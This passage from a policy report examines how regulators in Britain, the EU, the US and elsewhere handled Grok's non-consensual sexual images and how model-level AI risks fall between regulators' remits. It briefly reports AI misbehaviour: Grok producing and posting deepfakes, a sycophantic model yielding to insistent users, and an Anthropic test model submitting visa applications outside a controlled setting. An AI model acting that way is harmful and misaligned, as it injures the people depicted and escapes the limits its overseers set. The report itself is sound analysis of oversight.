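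The change was also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). On the day the European Commission opened its case, the Guardian reported that a Commission official was not convinced by X's fixes either (Rankin, *EU*, 2026).

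Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest because their communications laws let officials order internet providers to block a service without first going to court. Neither government had to prove that X had broken a particular duty. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days and Indonesia's 22, and both governments restored access after X promised safeguards. The blocks also stopped people from using Grok lawfully unless they used a VPN.

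Ofcom can ask a court for a similar block, but only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance. In its *Ofcom update* (2026), the regulator called this a significant intervention that it was unlikely to make routinely because of its effect on freedom of expression.

### The cases in December 2026

| Authority | Strongest measures available | State of the case in early December |
|---|---|---|
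| Ofcom | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; court order to block X | Open, with no provisional decision by its October update |
| European Commission | Interim measures; fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Open |
| ICO | Order to stop using personal data; fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | Apparently open |
| Ireland's DPC | Order to stop using personal data; fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Apparently open |
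| Canada's privacy commissioner | Recommendations | Finding made in June |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Block | Blocks lifted |

Canada's privacy commissioner is the only authority known to have reached a finding (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026), but the commissioner cannot order X to do anything.

Ofcom began with four groups of duties: assessing the risk from illegal content, protecting users from it, assessing risks to children, and protecting children from harmful material such as pornography. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom ran what it called a behavioural audit in February and March, in which staff tested X and Grok from accounts it controlled. Those tests came after X's January changes, so they can show how well the changes worked but not what Grok did at the height of the scandal. Ofcom needs X's records to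 establish that, and has demanded them under its formal powers.

Ofcom also discovered that some accounts without verified ages could reach pornography behind X's age gates. The problem had little to do with Grok, and X fixed it at once. In October Ofcom set aside the child protection duties to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the regulator has made no findings on those duties and may return to them. Children got better protection quickly, but other companies did not learn whether X's earlier checks had been lawful.

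The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. The Digital Services Act also requires a separate risk report before a platform launches a feature that critically affects its risks, and the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists failure to produce this report among the suspected breaches.

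The evidence against X looks strong on that point. Vergnolle read the company's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. In one report, X described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle argues that it belongs in the reports because it is either part of X or a "related system" under the DSA. That argument is strong for the Grok account that posts in X's threads, but weaker for the separate Grok app.

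Enforcement can still be slow. The Commission opened an earlier DSA case against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later, over misleading blue ticks and other matters. The Commission says it has since accepted an action plan that gives X six months to make changes and then requires an audit.

Ireland's inquiry concerns the use of people's personal data to make the images. The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) is checking whether X had a legal basis, built in data protection from the start, and carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reports that in November, in a separate matter, X agreed to the DPC's request to stop training its models on information about other people gathered by an AI agent called Grok Bot.

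### Work done twice, and work that nobody could do

Ofcom and the European Commission are asking whether X considered the danger before it let Grok edit photographs, and the DPC and the ICO are asking whether anyone assessed the risk to the people in those photographs. All four presumably want many of the same design documents, test results and emails.

Some of this repetition is unavoidable, because British regulators cannot enforce EU law. It also has benefits. If the DPC concluded that X had a legal basis for processing the photographs, the Commission could still find that X had neglected the risk to women and children. But X has to answer each demand separately, and each authority needs staff who understand how Grok works.

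Once the Commission opens a DSA case, national authorities lose their DSA powers over the same suspected breaches, according to the press release reproduced by IT-Online. Ireland's media regulator therefore assists the Commission instead of running its own case. No equivalent rule exists between the DSA and the GDPR, so the DPC can continue its GDPR case.

In *bpost* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice allowed two authorities to punish a company for the same conduct under different laws, provided that clear rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty is proportionate. If the Commission and the DPC both fine X, X will probably argue that they failed one of these conditions. Good coordination would help both fines survive an appeal.

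The gap in Britain is clearest when nobody shares the image. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to the standalone Grok app, asks for a nude version and keeps it on his phone. Ofcom's illegal content duties do not apply, because no other user sees the picture and Grok did not search the web to make it. If the picture is pornographic, Ofcom can require age checks, but these would not stop an adult. In February Ofcom wrote that it could not investigate whether the standalone service had created illegal images. The ICO can act because the photograph is personal data.

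If the user asks for a realistic sexual image of a child who does not exist, there may be no identifiable person, in which case data protection law does not cover the picture either. Possessing it is a crime, and the police can prosecute him, but neither Ofcom nor the ICO clearly has power to make the provider stop producing such images. Since 6 February it has also been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of a real person without consent, or to ask someone to, and enforcing that law also mainly involves the police and the user.

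The EU had a similar gap until 2 December 2026, when a ban on such AI systems took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, whether or not anyone shares them. It applies to a provider if making such material is the system's purpose. It also applies if the system's design makes that result reasonably foreseeable and repeatable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. This second condition could apply to a general-purpose chatbot like Grok, which nobody sells mainly as a nudification app.

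Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not finished enforcing the DSA. That doubt is reasonable for images posted on X. But the DSA offered little against images made privately in a standalone app, and the new ban fills that gap, although it came into force 11 months after the scandal.

### Forums, task forces and agreements

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom. Three of them set it up in 2020, and the FCA joined a year later. The forum has no legal powers, so it cannot open a case, make a member act or decide which member should lead.

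Most of the forum's work helps companies and regulators before anything has gone wrong. From April 2024 it ran a year-long pilot, the AI and Digital Hub, which gave businesses a single informal answer to questions that concerned at least two member regulators. A start-up whose chatbot discusses pensions and stores bank statements could ask the FCA and the ICO together. The forum has also published research on how people use generative AI, and in October 2025 it asked businesses which rules made AI agents difficult to launch. The MHRA is not a member, so the maker of a symptom checker still has to approach it separately.

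The forum's members deal with each other directly on live cases. Ofcom and the ICO agreed in 2024 to identify companies of interest to both and to share information about those companies where the law allows. In its February update on Grok, Ofcom described close contact with the ICO and did not mention the forum.

The EDPB's ChatGPT task force began work two weeks after Italy's ban, before OpenAI had a lead authority. It drew up a common questionnaire so OpenAI did not have to answer different questions in each country. By the time it published its preliminary views, Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority. In February 2025 the EDPB widened the group's work to AI enforcement in general. The task force has also helped authorities interpret the law consistently, but it could not adopt a decision against OpenAI, and it did not prevent the dispute over competence that undid the Italian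 fine.

Agreements across borders are looser still. The European Commission has had administrative arrangements with Ofcom and Australia's eSafety since 2024, under which they exchange expertise and information. In February 2026 about 60 data protection authorities issued a non-binding joint statement on AI-generated images of real people, telling companies to build in safeguards and remove harmful pictures quickly. Canada's privacy authorities went further in their joint ChatGPT investigation, sharing interviews and tests, but still disagreed about the outcome.

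### The EU's AI Office

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

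The office can demand documents and answers from a provider. If these are not enough, it can test the model, with access to its source code where necessary. It can then require the provider to fix a breach or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine for breaching a model provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices, which now include sexual deepfakes, it is €35 million or 7%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for breaching those duties and €700 million for a prohibited practice. Its maximum fine would be €400 million under the GDPR and €600 million under the DSA.

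The Act leaves the detailed procedure for fining model providers to a separate regulation, which the Commission has published in draft. The regulation will set out how the Commission runs a case and protects the company's right to respond. These details matter because the Italian fine on OpenAI was overturned without any ruling on ChatGPT's conduct, and providers will look for similar ways to challenge fines under the Act.

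Which regulator supervises a product built on a model depends on who made the model and the product, and on what the product is for. The omnibus amendments of July 2026 gave the AI Office exclusive power over a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its model. The office is also responsible for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for several regulated fields.

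| Product | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the product under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI Office | AI Office |
| Grok, on X or in its own app | AI Office | AI Office |
| Small companion app that rents a model | AI Office | National authority |
| Symptom checker classed as a medical device | AI Office | National authority, even if one company made both parts |
| Bank's system for assessing borrowers | AI Office | National authority, normally the financial supervisor |

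The medical example shows how dividing the work between two authorities could leave a gap. If the symptom checker starts missing heart attacks after the model's provider updates the model, the national authority can act against the checker, but the AI Office supervises the company that caused the problem. The Act lets a national authority ask the office for help when it cannot get the information it needs about a model. Companies that build on a model can also complain through a dedicated channel. In both cases, the national authority remains responsible for judging the device and the AI Office for judging the model.

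For now the national authority has less to enforce, because the omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. Until then the symptom checker has to meet device law but not the AI Act's additional requirements for testing, records and human oversight. The Dutch authority argues that chatbots giving voting advice should count as high-risk, but even if that argument prevailed, the high-risk rules would not apply to them before December 2027.

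The Commission notes that enforcement depends on member states choosing national authorities and giving them enough resources. The AI Office and national authorities can both consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, but the panel cannot replace local inspectors.

### The American division of work

In a national framework for AI published on 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress not create a new federal body to make rules for AI. It said existing agencies with expertise in their fields should oversee the use of AI, with help from standards developed by industry. This matches how the FDA, the SEC and the FTC have handled chatbots so far, but the framework gives them no new powers.

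The framework also asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI. States would keep general laws that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children, so the suits against OpenAI under consumer law could probably continue in some form. States would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models, or to penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model.

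The Grok case shows how much could depend on that last restriction. A user typed the request, but xAI's model made the picture and posted it. xAI could call this the user's unlawful conduct, and California could answer that Grok did the unlawful part.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in his order of December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Supporters of a single federal standard argue that a company cannot sensibly train a different model for each of 50 states. Many state officials reply that federal officials want to remove state rules without replacing them with anything comparable. Congress has been reluctant to side with the president. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation.

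The White House has since added a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders Trump named on 4 October 2026. They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads, whereas *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) names Clayton as chair and Michael as a vice chair.

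The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It rests on the president's power to organise the executive branch, so it cannot itself fine companies or compel them to answer questions. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models, and did not discuss new laws or rules.

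It has nevertheless told AI companies to report incidents. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards). The first incident it took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

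The companies have reasons to cooperate even without a legal duty. In September their chief executives signed an accord with Trump that he calls "morally binding", and Ferguson's own agency, the FTC, can issue subpoenas. News of its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic broke on the day the force adopted its charter. Ferguson's role in both bodies could also discourage candour, because a company that promptly reports a failure to the force may be giving evidence to the head of the agency investigating it. Aviation regulators have addressed a similar problem by limiting the use of voluntary safety reports in enforcement. The force could recommend comparable protection for AI companies, but it has no statutory authority, so its promise would not bind the state attorneys general who are suing OpenAI.

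## Tracing cross-cutting risks through the regulators' remits

At least eight authorities could claim jurisdiction over part of the Grok case, because the pictures harmed identifiable people on a large social network. Cross-cutting risks fit less well within any regulator's remit, because they come from the model itself and can appear in any sector where people use it. For example, a model that tends to give way when a user insists may agree with a patient that she can stop her tablets, with a saver that an exit fee doesn't matter, and with a hacker that he is really a security tester. A medical regulator, a financial regulator and the police would each see a different problem, and none of them is responsible for the weakness in the model that causes all three.

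### A test of five questions

Whether existing regulators can deal with such a risk depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Does some regulator have a legal duty to address it?
2. Does that regulator's power reach the provider?
3. Can the regulator see how the provider built and tested the model?
4. Can it act before release?
5. Can it require a change to the model itself?

A regulator with no power over a provider can do little about a risk except warn people, which is roughly the FCA's position on pension advice from general chatbots. A provider's own tests can show that it knew of a weakness. Acting before release matters most when the harm is irreversible or when the provider publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Making one bank withdraw its chatbot doesn't change the underlying model, which can go on giving the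 same answers in a hundred other services.

The test leaves out staff and money, so a regulator could pass on all five counts and still do nothing.

The table applies the test to Britain's existing regulators in early December 2026, since Britain has chosen to rely on them.

| Risk | Legal duty? | Reaches the provider? | Sees building and testing? | Acts before release? | Can require a change to the model? |
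|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement of self-harm | Ofcom, for chatbots under the Online Safety Act | Yes, if the provider runs the chatbot | Yes, for those chatbots | Partly: companies must assess risks but need no approval | Partly: Ofcom can require a safer service, and the company chooses how |
| Wrong answers on health or money | MHRA and FCA, for medical devices and authorised firms | Usually only the deployer | Only what the deployer holds | Yes for devices, no for general chatbots | No, but they can stop a deployer's product |
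| Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | None for the model's abilities | No | No; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | No | No |
| Harm by a model under internal testing | None specific to testing | Only under general law, usually after harm | No | No | No |
| One model's flaw in many sectors | Each regulator for its own field, none for the whole | Only for services designated as critical to finance | Only for those services | No | Doubtful, even for those services |

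### Where the answers run out

Of the risks traced here, self-harm is the one existing regulators cover best. The main gap is private companion apps, which ministers can already close. Even then, if an app uses another company's model, Ofcom would deal with the app's owner and not the model's provider. This matters less for self-harm than for the other risks, because the app's owner can see the whole conversation and check the user's age. A filter and an age check in the app can therefore prevent much of the harm without anyone retraining the model.

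Health and financial regulators have strong powers over companies that often can't fix the faults in the models they use. If an insurer's chatbot states an exit fee that doesn't exist, the FCA can make the insurer take the chatbot down. The insurer can give the model better documents or switch to another one, but it can't fix the model's tendency to guess. The FDA's proposed master file would give a regulator some information about the model, but it is voluntary.

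Help with cyberattacks or weapons is harder to assign to a regulator because it doesn't belong to a particular sector. The police can prosecute an attacker, and the Health and Safety Executive inspects laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. If a chatbot is within Ofcom's remit, Ofcom might treat some weapon-making instructions on it as illegal terrorist content, but much of the technical help an attacker needs is legal to publish.

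Financial regulators have addressed the cyber risk by telling firms that could be attacked to defend themselves. In a joint statement in May 2026, the UK Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England told firms to find and fix weaknesses in their software faster, manage risks from suppliers and consider whether their insurance was adequate. They judged that the cyber capabilities of leading models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

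A month later, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, said the danger depends on how fast models improve, how far their abilities spread to malicious people, and how quickly firms adapt. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) proposes a good deal of work on the third factor, but the Bank has almost no influence over the first two.

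The committee also pointed out that faster patching can itself cause outages. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reports in its summary of the Bank's July stability report that Anthropic had identified 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, across 281 projects. Some of the candidates may be false alarms, but firms could still face many more repairs than they are used to making, and each repair could break something.

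The same summary cites evidence from the AI Security Institute that models with public weights may lag the leading models by only four to eight months. If so, a rule that kept a dangerous ability out of the leading models would give defenders only months to prepare, unless it also covered the models with public weights. A bank can fix many software vulnerabilities in six months, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly, so the power to act before release matters more for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

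Internal testing has the weakest coverage in the table because most of these laws apply to a product on the market, a customer, or personal data. Models under test have already affected organisations outside the companies testing them. After such an incident, an authority may find a general law to use, as California has done in its suit against OpenAI, but a British regulator would have no obvious reason to know about the test beforehand. The important moment for regulators is when the developer first gives the model tools or a connection to other people's systems, rather than its release, which may never happen.

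### Many firms, one model

In an invented example, ten banks each run a chatbot with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the banks use ten unrelated models, the chance that all ten chatbots fail in the same month is practically zero. If they share one model and the failure comes from that model, the chance is 2%, or about once in four years. A supervisor who examines only one bank will find the same 2% in both cases.

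In February, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of practitioners and experts, discussed how little control firms may have over changes that suppliers make to their models, often at short notice. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they identified this dependence as a possible source of correlated risk, meaning that many firms could go wrong together. The Bank records that by June a working group had added that concentration arises mainly at the level of models and computing power, where firms have few alternatives. The group drew partly on a survey of its own professional network, so the finding is better evidence of what well-placed people think than of the state of the market.

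Firms could also cause harm collectively even if none of their systems is flawed in the ordinary sense. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The worry is herding, where many agents that read the same news in the same way may all sell at once, even though each sale could look sensible to the bank that made it.

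Britain has one power designed for shared suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms. The Bank, its supervisory arm (the Prudential Regulation Authority) and the FCA then oversee the services concerned, and can make rules for them, demand information and give directions. Announcing the first designations, the FCA's Nikhil Rathi said that when thousands of firms share a provider, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system" (International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

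*Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists the nine companies designated by 17 November. Four are cloud providers (Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle), and the others include Bloomberg and the payments company Form3. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Oversight covers only specific services, so designating a cloud company does not automatically cover every model it develops or rents out. Its purpose is to protect the financial system, so if the Treasury designated a model's provider, any benefit to a hospital using the same model would be incidental.

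The strongest remedy, shutting a model down, is also harder to use when firms share the model. UK Finance notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. A regulator that ordered a dangerous model offline might therefore cause the outage it feared. It would need a milder option, such as making the provider restore an earlier version, and would need to know which customers could not manage without the service for a day.

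### Studies of what the law covers

The most direct test of British legal protection is a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, and the law firm AWO. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) dates it to 1 December 2025. The study concerns "Advanced AI Assistants", conversational apps that are built on foundation models, adapt to the user and take on human-like roles. The institute and AWO invented four realistic scenarios, listed the harms that might follow, and examined whether the law of England and Wales would protect the people affected.

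Smakman (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes the scenarios in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*. The table lists each scenario with the regulator whose remit is closest to it.

| Scenario | Harms considered | Nearest British regulator and the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A wellbeing assistant misses signs that a user is getting worse | Psychological harm, dependency, withdrawal from other people | MHRA, but emotional support is probably not a medical purpose |
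| A personal assistant makes poor purchases and investments for its user | Financial loss, loss of choice | FCA, but only if the company carries on a regulated activity |
| A legal centre's assistant gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims | Lost income or entitlements | Regulators of lawyers, but the law does not reserve general legal advice for lawyers |
| A companion gradually pushes a user towards intolerant political views | Manipulation, distorted opinion | None clearly |

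The study found significant gaps in all four scenarios, and Smakman gives several reasons for them. Stronger protections, such as the rules for medical devices, tend to apply in full or not at all. Data protection law lets people learn in general how a company handles their information, but not why an assistant behaved as it did in their case. Someone who sues may have to prove that the developer fell below a proper standard of care, and that standard is not settled for a model that makes things up. Users who trust an assistant may not notice the harm, and a court may count their failure to limit it against them. Some harms, such as a slow change in someone's political opinions, hardly fit existing law.

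Hypothetical cases cannot show how often people suffer these harms, and the institute that chose the scenarios favours stronger regulation, but one well-built example is enough to prove that a gap exists. A more important limit is that much of the analysis concerns redress for individuals rather than whether a regulator can act. A user who cannot obtain a company's records will probably lose in court, whereas a regulator with jurisdiction can demand them. The results therefore reflect worse on private lawsuits than on public enforcement. MLex quotes the phrase "no meaningful protection" from the study, but the study's formal conclusion, reproduced in Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*, is that the law gives "insufficient protection", which is easier to defend.

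Later research supports the legal scenario. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned a search for standards that apply to AI tools giving legal advice to consumers. Almost all the standards were written for other purposes or were not binding, according to New Law Journal's *Regulator finds gaps in AI safeguards*. Consumers in a companion study wanted safeguards before they would use such tools, including a guaranteed minimum level of accuracy and constant human oversight.

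The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) had already used three tests of its own (coverage, capability and urgency) and found significant gaps in Britain's "diffuse" network of regulators. Parliamentary committees have since reached similar conclusions from witness evidence. Two of the ten gaps that the Commons business committee listed in November 2026 correspond closely to questions in the test above: the lack of a power to obtain access to a model and too little power to halt a deployment.

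The EU has a similar gap. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), a review by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that harm done in a closed conversation with a standalone chatbot can fall between the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The review was written before the Commission designated ChatGPT.

### The case for regulating by sector

Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, defended Britain's approach in the House of Lords in November 2025, saying that "AI is already regulated in the UK" (quoted by Bird & Bird). She argued that regulators who work in a particular context can tailor their response as the technology changes.

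The argument about context is a good one, because whether "stop the tablets three days before the operation" is sound advice depends on the tablets, the operation and the patient. A medical regulator has doctors who know this and collects reports when such advice goes wrong. A regulator of models would see the sentence as one of thousands of test items, with no actual patient involved. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, a submission to Parliament by a group of academics, supports sector-specific frameworks for fields such as healthcare and aviation, where safety depends on this kind of knowledge.

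Existing regulators can also act now. In its April reply to the Commons Treasury Committee, the Treasury pointed out that financial firms must already manage the risks from technology, including AI. In 2023, the Bank had issued principles for managing the risks of models. They applied to any technology but included factors relevant to AI, so the Bank did not need a new law when banks began to use language models. Courts can also recognise a wrong dose or an unsuitable pension, whereas "a safe model" has no settled meaning and a company could spend years in court arguing about it.

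Firms seem content with the arrangement. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports that contributors to the review asked for clarity about how to interpret the present system, not for a different one. Regulated firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, but they would presumably complain if the existing ones were unworkable.

Setting up a new regulator takes a long time, and even giving an existing one new powers can take years. The government proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019 and later gave the job to Ofcom. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first main safety duties took effect in March 2025, almost six years after the proposal. A regulator for language models announced today might still be hiring staff when the models it was meant to oversee are no longer in use.

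Another advantage of regulating by sector is that a regulator's mistakes stay fairly small. A bad FCA rule for chatbots would hurt financial customers but leave hospitals unaffected. A model regulator's mistakes could affect many sectors at once. For example, pharmacists, farmers and poison specialists could all lose useful answers if it wrongly ordered a provider to remove knowledge of toxic chemicals.

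### The case against, with the replies

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Joint Committee on Human Rights object that harms fall between the regulators' remits. Ministers can answer that they will extend a remit when they find a gap, as they plan to do for chatbots under the Online Safety Act. This works when the gap is close to a regulator's existing work. Ofcom knows about self-harm online, so it could readily extend that work to private chats with AI companions. But no regulator does work close to overseeing a single model that can help design a pathogen, plan a cyberattack and write school essays.

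Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace this difficulty to the government's decision, made before ChatGPT's release, to regulate only the uses of AI. The three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and want a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. They would keep existing bodies for most other purposes, so they disagree with ministers mainly about how to regulate that development.

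A second objection is that deployers must answer for models they do not fully control. Mills accepted that firms remain accountable "even where aspects of model behaviour, performance and change sit outside their direct control", and the human rights committee believes developers already pass too much liability down the chain. The best reply is that accountability gives deployers a reason to bargain. A large bank whose executives are personally answerable can, and probably will, insist on advance notice of updates, test each new version before its customers see it, and switch providers if its provider refuses.

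A GP surgery or a credit union can't bargain like that. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum reports that firms it spoke to about AI agents warned that heavy reliance on a few model providers worsens the imbalance of power and can introduce failures. Even the bank can only choose among the models on offer. If all of them give way to an insistent user, the bank can avoid the problem only by limiting what its chatbot does.

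Regulators may also make conflicting demands. Ritchie and colleagues recall that the government's 2021 AI strategy listed inconsistent approaches across sectors and overlapping mandates among the drawbacks of the government's own method. Conversation records are a likely example. A medical regulator may want a company to keep them so that it can trace errors, while a data protection authority may want them deleted. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that a single regulator would face the same conflict between safety and privacy, and that with two regulators outsiders can at least see the argument. But a company cannot both keep and delete the same record, and no forum in Britain has the authority to settle the matter.

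The charge of late action has the clearest timeline to support it. Rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, recommended that it designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, a Labour MP, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable" (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). The first designations took effect on 13 July, more than 18 months after the rules. The Treasury has now designated the big cloud companies and has a few weeks left to meet the committee's deadline for AI providers.

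The Bank of England rejected the Treasury Committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". Its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) explains that the Financial Policy Committee had already chosen four areas to monitor in April 2025, including the risks from AI service providers. The Bank also made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. An authority that studies a risk before making rules may regulate it better, but the Bank's defence is weaker on shared suppliers, because Parliament had already given the authorities the power to act and they delayed using it.

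### Three remedies compared

Legislators could widen the remits of existing regulators, make those regulators work together more closely, or place duties on providers regardless of how people use their models. The EU and California have both chosen the third option, with quite different powers.

| Question | Wider remits | Stronger coordination | EU model-level rules | California's model-level rules |
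|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty? | Yes, where a suitable regulator exists | No | Yes, for systemic risks from the most capable models | Partly: the state enforces developers' reporting and safety plans |
| Reaches the provider? | If the new law names providers | No | Yes | Yes, for developers of the largest models |
| Sees building and testing? | Usually | Partly, by sharing what regulators hold | Yes | Partly, through published documents and reports |
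| Acts before release? | Sometimes | No | Partly: duties but no approval | Partly: disclosure but no approval |
| Can require a change to the model? | Rarely | No | Yes | No |

Wider remits would help most with self-harm and bad advice, where ministers could extend the Online Safety Act and the FCA's perimeter. The Treasury could also designate a model's provider as a critical third party, which would resolve the questions about reach and information for finance. Mills wanted the FCA to ask for stronger powers under that regime in the longer term. But each extension covers only one field, so if the financial, medical and legal regulators each gained power over the same provider, it could face three sets of demands about one model.

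Coordination would reduce that burden and takes few resources. Regulators could agree on one questionnaire, or warn each other when a model update causes trouble in one sector. The Financial Policy Committee wants deeper coordination with key suppliers and with authorities at home and abroad. The DRCF's programme for 2026/27 is more modest. According to the law firm Ashurst, it covers consumer robots, new ways for people to interact with digital services, and people's real experience of new technology. These are reasonable subjects to research, but coordination doesn't give the four regulators any power over a provider that they lack individually.

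The EU's AI Act resolves the most questions. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the provider used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and the provider's duties then include trying to make the model misbehave and reporting serious incidents. Together with the AI Office's powers, these duties fill much of the regulatory gap for weapons and cyberattacks. The Act helps less with pension advice, because its most demanding duties concern large-scale harm.

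The Act is weak on internal testing because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this exclusion for models intended for the market by treating the duty to assess systemic risk as applying throughout the model's life, from the main training run onwards. A developer that built a model only for its own research could still argue that the Act did not apply.

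California took the opposite approach with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

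So California should hear about some dangers inside a company that the EU might not, but the Act gives nobody the power to order a change to the model. It also defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A chatbot that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations would probably fall outside that definition. Both laws' thresholds depend on computing power, so they will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. The EU is partly protected against this because it can also designate models below its threshold.

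Britain would have trouble copying the EU's strongest power. Ritchie and colleagues observe that the country has neither the EU's ability to shape markets nor America's direct influence over the industry. If a British regulator ordered a change that a provider disliked, the provider could offer a worse version in Britain or leave. An order backed by several countries would be harder to refuse. This is one argument for the international agreement the Prime Minister wants, but not for waiting until 2027 to obtain basic information about models already in use.

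A body enforcing model-level rules would still need help from the sector regulators. If one model began giving dangerous answers in hospitals, banks and law centres, the AI Office could require its provider to fix it or withdraw it from the EU. But the Office would have to ask a health authority which hospitals relied on the model to triage emergency patients, and how long they could safely work without it.
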